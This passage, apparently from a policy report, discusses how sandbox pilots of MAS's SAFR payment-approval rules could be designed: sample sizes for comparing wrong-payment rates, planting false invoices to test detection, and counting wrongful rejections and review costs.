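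MAS's partners plan industry pilots and trials of SAFR in a sandbox, a controlled setting for testing financial products. These could produce better evidence if they compared similar payments under different approval rules and counted the wrong payments that reached the bank. The comparison would need about 23,500 payments under each rule to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 2 wrong payments in 1,000 and 1 in 1,000, at the usual 5% significance level.

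A pilot could get an answer much sooner by planting errors. With 200 false invoices under each rule, it could almost certainly distinguish a detection rate of 60% from one of 40%. It should also count the genuine payments that managers wrongly reject and the hours they spend on reviews, because a rule can reduce losses from wrong payments and still cost more than it saves.
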